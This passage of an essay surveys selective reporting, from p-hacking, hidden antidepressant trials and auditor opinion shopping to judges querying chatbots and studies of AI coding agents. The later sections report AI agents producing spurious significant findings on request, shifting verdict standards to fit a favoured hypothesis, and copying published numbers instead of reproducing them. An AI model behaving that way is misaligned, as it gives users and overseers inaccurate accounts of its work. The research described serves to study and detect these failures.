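Hudson's own solution is to use two forecasters and reward each with its accuracy score minus the other's. Suppose both know the true probabilities, and the hospital relies on the more optimistic forecast for each timetable. If both claim that A has a 20% chance, the hospital picks B and their scores cancel out. If one of them switches to the true 50%, the hospital picks A. The honest forecaster then expects an accuracy score of −0.69 and the other −0.92, so the honest one expects a reward of about 0.22. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable option no longer helps, because it raises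 both scores equally.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the best option and gets honest forecasts for it, though forecasts for the rejected options can still be somewhat wrong. In a toy environment, training with this score prevented the manipulation and could remove it from models that had already learned it. The main result assumes both forecasters know the true probabilities, a strong assumption for two language models with different gaps in their knowledge.

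Even an honest forecast can mislead people by leaving out a distinction they need. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to replace some old software. The manager values minor failures at 5, major failures at 0, and successes at 9 or 10. The new software fails less often, 25% of the time compared with 30%, but most of its failures are major. Given the full forecast, keeping the old software has the higher expected value, 7.60 against 7.45. If a shorter forecast gives correct probabilities but combines minor and major failures into "failure", and the manager assumes the two kinds are equally likely, the new software appears better, at 7.83 against 7.10.

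Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single forecaster include the distinctions that matter while leaving out the rest. They solve this by adding a second forecaster, who may split any category in the first one's report and earns a reward at the first one's expense if the split changes the manager's decision. The first forecaster then does best to include any distinction that could change that decision. One oracle without memory can play both roles, so in this case asking the same system again helps to expose an omission.

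## What p-hacking and opinion shopping show about human selection

Long before language models existed, scientists could choose among analyses and companies could choose among auditors. Some of these choices left records, so researchers could estimate how often people select and how much difference it makes.

### How researchers p-hack

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a researcher who runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one false positive. The same formula gives the chance of getting at least one wanted answer from repeated questions.

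Researchers seldom need 20 experiments to get a significant result, because one experiment offers many choices about how to collect and analyze the data. *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (Head, Holman and colleagues, 2015) lists the common ones. Researchers check the results midway and decide whether to collect more data. They record many outcomes and choose later which to report. They drop outliers, merge or split treatment groups, add or remove control variables, and stop the analysis once the p-value is low enough.

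Each of the three forms of selection has a counterpart in human research. A researcher who repeats a failed experiment with new participants and keeps the successful run is resampling. Adding participants after a disappointing test is similar, except that the old data stay in the sample. Researchers who analyse the same data in different ways until one gives the result they want are doing the equivalent of prompt shopping, since they keep changing the question. Leaving out an outcome, a treatment group or a whole study is selective reporting.

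To measure the effect of such choices, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed. They counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 0.05 level:

| Choice open to the researcher | Closest form of selection | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Report either of two related outcomes, or their average | Selective reporting | 9.5% |
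| Add 10 participants per group if the first 20 give no result | Resampling | 7.7% |
| Take gender into account or ignore it | Prompt shopping | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | Selective reporting | 12.6% |
| All four choices | All three | 60.7% |

The combined figure is so high because the choices multiply. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of treating gender and four comparisons between conditions allow 72 analyses. These overlap heavily, so the chance of at least one false positive is about the same as with 18 independent tests. A stricter threshold of 0.01 only partly solves the problem, because a researcher with all four choices still gets a false positive 21.5% of the time.

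Simmons and colleagues knew many people who believed that checking the results early made almost no difference. In their simulations, researchers who started with ten participants per group, tested again each time they added one to each group, and gave up at 50 per group got a false positive 22% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues also p-hacked a real experiment. They reported that 20 students were nearly a year and a half younger after hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after hearing an instrumental piece, with a p-value of 0.040. They had calculated the students' ages from their birth dates, so the song can't have caused the difference. Every statement in the report was true, but it left out 14 more students, a third song, and ten other questions, including one about Canadian quarterbacks. It also left out that the researchers had checked the result after roughly every ten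 students. The analysis adjusted for the age of each student's father, and the p-value was 0.33 without that adjustment.

### How many researchers do it

Head and colleagues cite a survey of psychologists at major American universities, which drew 2,155 responses to 5,964 invitations. The organisers promised one group of respondents that they would donate more to charity the more truthful the answers were, as judged by a scoring formula. In that group, 67% admitted omitting some of a study's outcomes from a paper, 58% admitted looking at the results before deciding whether to collect more data, and 50% admitted reporting only the studies that "worked". Among those who finished the survey, 94% admitted at least one of ten questionable practices. Only 1.7% admitted falsifying data.

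These figures count people who had ever used a practice, so they don't show that half of all papers omit failed studies. In a smaller survey at a conference, 64% of admissions were to using a practice "once or twice" and 10% to using it frequently. Most psychologists who left out outcomes also thought this was defensible, and sometimes it presumably was. They rated it 1.84 on average on a scale from 0 (indefensible) to 2 (defensible), whereas those who had falsified data rated falsification 0.16.

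Simmons and colleagues likewise blame self-serving judgment more than dishonesty. When several ways of handling outliers are reasonable, researchers can easily convince themselves that the one that gives a significant result is best.

### The results that go missing

The best evidence on missing results comes from cases where someone recorded every attempt. In the United States, drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all the trials they intend to use to support a new drug, specify their methods in advance, and submit the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

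The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, journals published 3 as failures and 11 as if they were positive, and did not publish the other 22. A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%.

In the 11 articles that reported a failure as a success, the main result wasn't the one the company had specified in advance. Nine of them omitted the specified result. This combines prompt shopping with selective reporting, because someone found a question with a better answer and then dropped the original.

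Selection made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. Their average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The benefit was still real, since 0.31 is clearly above zero.

Wording can also hide a failure. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers the same 74 trials and 31 newer ones. Journals published 25 of the 52 trials with negative or questionable results. Ten of those 25 were reported as positive, and another five had an abstract that declared the treatment effective. A reader in a hurry would have recognised only the remaining ten as failures.

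The problem has since shrunk. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for older drugs, and the exaggeration of the drugs' efficacy halved from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. New rules on registering trials and disclosing results may have helped, but the cause is uncertain because the newer group included only 15 negative trials and its trials were typically three times as large.

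Results can go unpublished even when no commercial interests are involved. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 survey experiments run between 2002 and 2012 by TESS, an American programme that lets social scientists put questions to representative samples of the public. Reviewers had approved each proposal before the experiment was run, so the unpublished studies weren't simply the badly designed ones.

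About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results, in which most of the hypotheses found no support. Journals had little direct role in this gap. The researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and once they had written a paper, the strength of its results made no significant difference to whether it was published.

Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen believed that nobody would publish the results, and nine had moved on to other work. The remaining two in effect asked their question again, using smaller and less representative samples, and later published papers that supported their original hypotheses.

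Social scientists also seem to have improved. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* examined later TESS projects and found that researchers still tended to leave null results unwritten, but much less than before. Null results remain scarce in print, though. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles published from 2010 to 2024. Among the articles that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in the abstract.

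### Honest analysts who disagree

P-hacking is possible only when different analyses of the same data can give different results. Several research groups have measured how much honest analysts' results differ by giving many of them the same data and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

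In a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. They promised everyone co-authorship whatever the results, which removed the usual reason to hunt for significance. Of the teams' 1,253 statistical estimates, just over half showed no significant effect, a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that it increased support.

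The teams also interpreted their results differently. Some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained almost none of the differences. Even after Breznau and colleagues had catalogued 107 common decisions, 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

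These results are the closest thing to a distribution of answers from human experts, and a selector could exploit it without corrupting anyone. Suppose a think tank wants support for the hypothesis and hires teams at random. Each team would have a 26% chance (23/89) of supporting it. If the think tank hired five teams and could choose which report to publish, it would have a 78% chance of getting at least one that supported the hypothesis.

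In a published comment, *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, because the survey asked about six areas of policy and the data included more than one measure of immigration. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a general hypothesis and some suitable data. Both points seem fair. If Engzell is right, some of the spread comes from teams answering different questions, so the think tank would still get its report, but by something closer to prompt shopping than to resampling.

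### Shopping for an auditor

An auditor resembles an oracle more closely than a scientist does, because the auditor is supposed to have no stake in whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The company does have a stake, and it has a large say in who the auditor is. Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor who will approve accounts that another auditor would criticise. It doesn't require a dishonest auditor, because competent auditors can disagree about, for example, whether a struggling company will survive the year.

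Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, argued that early studies of opinion shopping had made the wrong comparison. They found that companies were more likely to change auditors after an unfavourable report, but that the next auditor usually gave them an unfavourable report too, which suggested that opinion shopping didn't work. However, a company in trouble this year will often be in trouble next year whoever audits it, so the new auditor's report should be compared with the one the old auditor would have given. Suppose 100 companies change auditors after a bad report and 70 of them get another one. If 85 would have got another bad report from their old auditor, then 15 companies avoided one by changing.

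Nobody can observe the report a company would have received from the auditor it didn't use, so Lennox estimated these reports for British companies with a statistical model. The companies tended to keep or change auditors depending on which gave them the better chance of a clean report, and they would have received more unfavourable reports if they had made the opposite choices. A company that seems loyal to its auditor can therefore be opinion shopping by keeping a lenient one.

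Later studies that built on this method reached similar conclusions. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) found that Chinese companies obtained better opinions by changing the partner in charge of the audit within the same audit firm. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) found that American companies shopped for opinions on their financial controls, especially where competition between audit firms was stronger. All these results depend on estimates of reports that nobody wrote, and those estimates could be wrong if companies and auditors knew something important that the model left out.

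Auditing also has safeguards that chatbots lack. A listed American company must announce a change of auditor, and the new auditor must ask the old one about disagreements with management. Someone who consults three chatbots about a business plan doesn't have to tell anyone, and the third chatbot has no way to contact the first two.

### Evidence that the damage is limited

P-hacking doesn't necessarily change what a whole field believes. Head and colleagues looked for signs of it in the p-values of open-access papers. When an effect is real, very small p-values are more common than ones just under 0.05, and when there is no effect, all p-values are equally common. Researchers who adjust an analysis until it barely reaches significance produce extra p-values just below 0.05.

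Head and colleagues found such a bump, but it was small. Papers in medicine and health contained 1,785 p-values between 0.045 and 0.05, compared with 1,477 between 0.04 and 0.045. The surplus of 308 is about 0.5% of the roughly 62,000 significant p-values in that field. Across all disciplines, about three quarters of significant p-values were below 0.025, which suggests that researchers were mostly studying real effects.

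Head and colleagues also examined 12 sets of studies whose results biologists had pooled in meta-analyses. Only one set had a statistically significant bump, and the bump was no longer significant when they excluded p-values wrongly reported as below 0.05. They concluded that p-hacking probably doesn't drastically alter the consensus that meta-analyses reach.

However, this test only detects researchers who stop as soon as they get below 0.05. It misses those who repeat whole experiments and hide the failures, because they leave no bump. It would also miss much of what happened to the antidepressant trials. *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking* adds that an automated search has little control over which p-values it collects.

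P-hacking can even make published estimates more accurate on average, according to a model in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026). If journals strongly prefer significant results, most published studies will have unusually large estimates. Researchers who push a result just past the significance threshold add studies with smaller estimates to the literature, and these are closer to the truth. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have removed up to 54% of the publication bias in research on behavioural nudges, but increased it by 27% in research on development aid.

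This benefit comes only from what Cai and colleagues call slow p-hacking, which changes a result a little at a time. In fast p-hacking, researchers discard the result and draw a new one, as people do when they resample an oracle. In the model, fast p-hacking always makes the bias worse.

Machine-learning researchers had a similar worry about test sets, the collections of questions on which they compare programs. If they keep using one test set, they may select programs that happen to suit it. The risk depends on how long the test is and how people use the scores. Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best will score about 51.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With only 100 questions, it would score about 66%. Using the scores to combine programs can inflate the result more than picking the best one. On the longer test, if the roughly 500 programs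 that scored above half vote on each answer, their combined score will be about 57%, even though they all guessed at random.

In practice, people have done much less damage than this suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Contestants could submit many entries and see their scores on one test set, but the final ranking depended on another. The two scores usually agreed closely, and there was little evidence of substantial overfitting. Most contestants were presumably trying to solve the problem, and they knew that they would be ranked on a fresh test.

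*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more worrying case at Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, they received different scores, so a company could gain from luck alone by entering more versions. Some of the gain may also be real, because one version may please voters more than another. But visitors to the site couldn't tell how many versions had competed for each place in the ranking.

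### How far the comparison with oracles goes

The human cases support the basic worry about oracles. People with ordinary motives often select the results they like, mostly think they can defend doing so, and can mislead others with statements that are all true. But selection is easier in some respects with oracles than with experiments and audits, and harder in others.

Trying again takes far less time and effort with an oracle than with a drug trial or an audit. The older antidepressant trials typically had about 150 patients each. If a useless drug had a 5% chance of appearing to work in each trial, a company would need an average of 20 trials, with about 3,000 patients in total, to get one success. Asking a chatbot twenty questions takes a few minutes. Drug trials and audits therefore probably understate how often people will select among an oracle's answers. Reanalysing existing data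 is a better guide, because it also takes little effort to repeat.

Scientists also know roughly how often a valid test gives a false positive, because they set the threshold themselves, but oracle users usually have no such figure. Repeated querying can still be less of a problem with an oracle, because some oracles never give the wanted answer, whereas any experiment can produce it by chance.

An oracle may repeat the same mistake each time it is asked, whereas a repeated study with new participants brings new random errors. But asking again can still reveal selection. No doctor could have repeated 74 drug trials to find out that the journals were too optimistic, but a colleague who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask again in minutes, as long as the model is still available and the person who first asked shares the exact wording.

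Most answers from an oracle never go through anything like peer review. Journals have referees, and regulators oversee auditors and drug companies, but when an employee shows the boss a chatbot's forecast, there may be no one whose job is to ask what other forecasts it gave. Peer review can also encourage selection, though, because the fear of rejection led many of the TESS researchers to abandon their null results. Someone who consults an oracle in private doesn't face that pressure from journals, but may still have a boss who prefers good news.

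## Experiments on selection with language models

The researcher in Thomas and colleagues' example, who rewords a prompt until an intervention seems to make people eat less, was hypothetical. Baumann and colleagues measured how often such a search would succeed. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, in which people had assigned texts to categories such as left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 language models label the same texts, with five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human and the model labels. A typical hypothesis was that the manifestos of Britain's Conservative Party contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour's.

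For 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups of texts, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Some combination almost always gave the correct conclusion too, so a researcher who tried them all could usually choose which finding to report. The models ran at temperature zero, so the differing results came almost entirely from changing the model or prompt and hardly at all from resampling.

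Baumann and colleagues also used a regression to identify what predicts a wrong conclusion when nobody is trying to get one. Prompt style accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation that the regression explained. This is consistent with the 94.4% figure because the two measure different things.

Suppose there are 90 combinations of model and prompt, and each independently gives a false positive for 3% of hypotheses. An honest researcher who picks one combination at random is wrong 3% of the time. A prompt shopper who tries all 90 finds at least one false positive for 94% of hypotheses (1 − 0.97^90). Every prompt has the same error rate, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in error, but the shopper only needs one that gives a false positive for the hypothesis being tested.

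The regression also compared prompts only by whether they included worked examples and whether their instructions were detailed or brief. It didn't compare one paraphrase with another. It explained just 15% of the variation in errors, so particular wordings could still matter for particular hypotheses.

The real false positive rates were much higher than 3%, at 26–33% for a randomly chosen prompt, depending on the model. If the combinations had erred independently, the seven best models alone would have produced a false positive for practically every hypothesis. They did so for only 69.7%, evidently because good models tend to go wrong on the same hypotheses. For the other 30%, someone seeking a false positive could not have gotten one from those seven models with any of the tested prompts. The 94.4% also depends on using 18 models, some of them very small, so it doesn't show the effect of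 rewording alone.

Even accurate labels can lead to false findings. Suppose half of the statements in both the Conservative and Labour manifestos are right-wing, and a model labels 1,000 statements from each. Its only errors are that it misses a tenth of Labour's right-wing statements. The labels are 97.5% accurate overall, but they show 50% right-wing statements for the Conservatives and 45% for Labour, a difference with a p-value of 0.025.

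Human labels offered the best protection against false positives. When the researchers discarded the models' labels and tested each hypothesis on 100 randomly chosen texts with human labels, the false positive rate was around 10%. When they mixed human and model labels without correction, the rate was at least 30%. However, a small sample misses more real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards human labels, because the researchers treated them as the truth and had first removed the texts on which annotators disagreed.

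Researchers could also try different instructions on human annotators and keep the labels they prefer, but each attempt means hiring and paying people again, whereas trying another prompt takes a few minutes. Many researchers skip human validation. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models and found that 85 recommended it, of which 48 ignored validation.

### Judges and the ordinary meaning of words

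American judges often have to decide how an ordinary reader would understand a word in a law, and a few have started asking chatbots. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that supporters expect this to limit "dictionary shopping", in which a judge checks different dictionaries until one has a definition that suits the judge.

According to Colorado Lawyer (2026), Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, looked through a range of dictionary definitions of "landscaping", couldn't find a single criterion in them, and had a clerk ask ChatGPT. He found its explanation more sensible than he had expected.

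Newsom's second case is more useful here because he asked repeatedly. Joseph Deleon pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, took the money and left within about a minute, apparently without touching anyone. Federal guidelines recommend a harsher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" somebody. Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for the court in *United States v. Deleon* that earlier decisions obliged it to uphold the harsher sentence. In a separate opinion, she concluded from dictionary definitions of "restrain" and "physically" that the phrase didn't cover what Deleon had done.

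Newsom agreed with her about the meaning of "physically restrained". Ordinary dictionaries don't define the whole phrase, as The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests* explains, so he turned to chatbots. He noticed that the wording of their replies varied slightly. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* describes his "humble little mini-experiment", in which he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each. He printed the 30 answers in an appendix and found that they shared a common core.

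Newsom resampled without selection and published every answer, so readers could judge whether the answers agreed. He also didn't steer the case, because precedent had already settled the result.

His method has two weaknesses, though. He compared the variation among the 30 answers to the variation a survey of millions of Americans would find, but the answers came from only three models, and a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found at best a moderate correlation between models' answers to questions of legal interpretation and people's answers to similar questions.

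The other weakness is that he repeated only one question. A prosecutor might ask whether a cashier who doesn't dare move because of a gun is physically restrained. Deleon's lawyer might ask whether a person can be physically restrained if nobody touches or confines them. Each could get a stable answer, and the two answers could conflict. Judges already differ in how specific they make their questions. Joshua Deahl, a judge on the District of Columbia's highest court, had to consider whether it was common knowledge that a hot car endangers a dog. He asked a chatbot about a dog left in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day, which was close to the facts of the case.

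Whether chatbots reduce dictionary shopping, as supporters hope, therefore depends on how judges use them. A judge can try any number of prompts but only so many dictionaries. If judges choose the wording privately and quote one reply, chatbots make shopping easier than dictionaries did. If a court prints every question and answer, as Newsom did, the losing side can at least try other wordings.

### Coding agents that disagree without being pushed

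A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs its own analysis code and reports a conclusion. Someone who gives it data and a question, then reads only the conclusion, is using it much like an oracle, but that conclusion may rest on dozens of choices they never see.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same data on trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024. The model Sonnet 4.6 ran 100 of the copies, and Opus 4.6 ran the other 50. Each agent tested the same six hypotheses, and nobody asked for a particular result.

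The agents still disagreed, often because of one choice. Their estimates of how fast trading volume had changed differed widely, and 95% of the variation came from whether they counted dollars or shares. The fund's price rose a great deal over the decade, so dollar volume grew faster than share volume. For market efficiency, two ways of computing the same kind of statistic gave typical estimates of opposite sign, +1.6% and −0.6% a year.

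Someone who wanted to report rising volume could rerun the agent until it counted dollars. Asking for dollars directly would be quicker, and the request would look normal. Changing the model would also change the odds of getting dollars, because Sonnet and Opus consistently preferred different measures.

Gao and Xiao then tried to get the agents to agree. Written reviews by other AI systems barely changed the spread. Showing every agent the five highest-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because the agents imitated those reports. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents found and copied one another's output. So when several agents agree, it matters whether any of them could see the others' work.

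### Asking for a particular result

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, also varied the instructions given to their AI agents. They used the data on football referees that 29 human teams had analysed, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American survey data on television news and political views. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. One set of instructions was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and another described it as plausible. Two more asked the agent to look for support, and the stronger of these openly encouraged p-hacking.

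A larger share of runs supported the hypothesis with the strongest instructions than with the sceptical ones. The gap ranged from 34 percentage points for television news to 66 for the programming trial. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference, so most of the gap came from telling the agents to search for support.

Another AI system, also based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each run for serious faults such as invented results. It read the whole transcript, including the code, so it had much more information than a journal referee who receives only the finished report. It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instructions and 21% of those with the sceptical ones. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

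Agents sometimes refuse to p-hack. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and its OpenAI counterpart, Codex, on four published political science datasets with little or no effect to find. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) says the agents refused direct requests for significant results as misconduct. When the researchers presented the same kind of search as a legitimate task, the agents carried it out, and they inflated the results more when the research design left more choices open. Such refusals protect against users who ask crudely, but those may not be the users to worry about. *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers asked four newer agents for a compelling finding in data with no real effects, the agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time.

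An instruction can also change the conclusion without changing the calculations much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, the question that Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under each set of instructions. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs with neutral instructions, and in 18 of 20 when told to favour defensible results that fitted the hypothesis.

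Instructing Claude Code to favour the hypothesis hardly changed its estimates. The share that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that chance could explain. But the agent changed how it reached a verdict from mixed estimates. With neutral instructions, it often committed itself to a rule, for example that at least four of six policy areas must show a significant negative effect, and half of its conclusions quoted such a rule. After the instruction to favour the hypothesis, only 2 of 20 did. In one run it declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the predicted direction, a standard that doesn't require any of them to be significant.

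The estimates showed almost no sign of the problem, but the conclusion was misleading. A similar mismatch has appeared in medical journals, where the abstract of a failed antidepressant trial described the treatment as effective. Codex was less compliant, with its supporting verdicts rising only from 3 to 5 out of 20, so the risk varies a lot between agents.

Balani and Panda gave a language model a fixed summary of results, so that it had no calculations to do, and asked it for a report. They did this 480 times, with four styles of request and four kinds of data, and another model judged whether each report drew the right conclusion. When the data showed a real effect, the reports were always right after a neutral request. After a demand for brutal criticism, 29 out of 30 wrongly cast doubt on the effect, so people who dislike a finding can also select the answers they want.

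However, the critical request told the model to look only for weaknesses, so its one-sided replies were partly what the user had asked for. They would mislead someone who was given them as a neutral assessment. When the user asked for good news about a study too small to settle anything, all 30 reports were wrong, but most declared too confidently that there was no effect, the opposite of what the user hoped for. When the summary contained an obvious alternative explanation for the result, the model never reached the wrong conclusion, whatever the request.

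An agent may also produce an expected answer because it has seen it. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, asked Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) to recalculate published results from the original data and code. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because something was missing. Both agents recognised all ten when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's success rate on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the printed number. Researchers who give an agent the result they hope to confirm may therefore get it back even when the agent hasn't reproduced it.

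### When a stated belief is enough

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, or that it strengthens it. They told the agent to analyse the data rigorously and didn't ask it to favour anything. The other beliefs were about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Most experiments used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, with 20 agents for each belief.

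Every agent had to work through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models and looked at the results before planning the next ten. At the end it chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between their results then widened each round, and widened further when the agents chose which analysis to report. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even when the immigration figures were shuffled between countries and years, which removed any real connection.

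The agents' notes help explain how this happened. Two agents with opposite beliefs ran a simple analysis and got much the same slightly negative result. The one that expected a negative effect took it as evidence consistent with its belief. The other suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and tried more elaborate models. That suspicion was reasonable, but an agent is more likely to look for such problems when a result conflicts with its assigned belief, just as people have more reason to look for an ambiguity in an answer they dislike.

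The agents also preferred different measures. Those with the pro-immigration belief more often counted new arrivals, which tended to give positive estimates. They less often counted all resident immigrants, which tended to give negative ones. Neither measure is a mistake, so reviewers had little to object to. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 and passed 31 by majority.

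Alizadeh and colleagues had also tested a stated belief, using the same question about immigration and the same survey series. They told the agents to act as a researcher who thought that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimates barely changed, and supporting verdicts rose only from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. These results appear to conflict with those of Miao and colleagues, but the experiments differed in several ways:

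| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Sonnet 4.6, repeated with GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| Comparison | Hypothesis described as plausible or implausible | Two opposing beliefs | One belief or none |
| Search | Up to the agent | Ten rounds of ten analyses | Up to the agent |
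| Main measure | Verdicts and p-values | One estimate chosen from 100 | Average of all estimates, and verdicts |
| Effect of belief | Modest | Clear | None detected |

The compulsory search is probably the main reason for the difference. If Miao and colleagues had stopped after the first round, they would also have found almost nothing. The number of analyses can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run in the neutral version of Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment. But those agents wrote a research plan before they started, while Miao and colleagues' agents revised their approach nine times after seeing results, and a belief could influence each revision.

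The choice of measure also affects whether a study can detect selection. Suppose an agent fits 100 models whose estimates average zero, then reports the most positive one. The reported estimate may be far from zero, but the average of all 100 doesn't reveal the selection. Alizadeh and colleagues compared averages across all the fitted models, so their test of the estimates could detect a change in what the agents explored but not a biased choice among the results. Their count of verdicts could have detected such a choice, but with 20 runs per condition, even a real rise from 10% to 25% would usually look like chance.

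Comparing two opposing beliefs also makes an effect easier to see than comparing one belief with none. If each belief moves the estimates by the same amount in opposite directions, the gap between the two beliefs is twice the gap between either belief and none. The belief Alizadeh and colleagues chose may have had an especially small effect, because the data already tended to produce estimates in that direction. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, 71% of the analyses that passed review gave a negative estimate.

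Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, though nobody has ruled them out. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex and GPT-5.4, only one version behind the GPT-5.5 that Alizadeh and colleagues used. The gaps also remained when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, so the fixed target in Bertran and colleagues' experiment doesn't explain their modest result. A direct test would be to give the same agents opposing beliefs and require only half of them to search in rounds.

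### Selection by the user and inside the agent

In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the agent chose its finding from 100 candidates, but a user would have asked one question and received one report. Counting the user's queries would therefore not reveal the selection. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, both the person and the agent selected. The person chose a slanted prompt that told Claude Code to favour the hypothesis, and the agent chose a verdict to match.

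A user can also get the wanted verdict by repeating a neutral prompt. Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in about 10% of neutral runs. If the runs are independent, 22 neutral runs have a 90% chance of producing at least one supporting verdict (1 − 0.9^22), the same chance as one run with the slanted instruction. Miao and colleagues' analyses each cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes. At that price, 22 runs would cost about $37.

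A model that largely resists a slanted instruction can still be vulnerable to selection. Codex supported the hypothesis in 15% of neutral runs and only 25% of runs with the slanted instruction, but 15 neutral runs would give a 91% chance of at least one supporting verdict. These rates come from only 20 runs each and could easily be off by a factor of two. Even if the neutral rate were 5%, 45 runs would give a 90% chance.

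Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the exact prompts they used. This would expose a slanted instruction, but readers would also need to know the number of runs to detect that someone sent the same neutral prompt 22 times and published one report. Selection inside an agent is easier to uncover if somebody keeps the agent's log, because it records analyses that a human researcher might never have written down. Miao and colleagues use such logs to calculate an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses an agent could have chosen.

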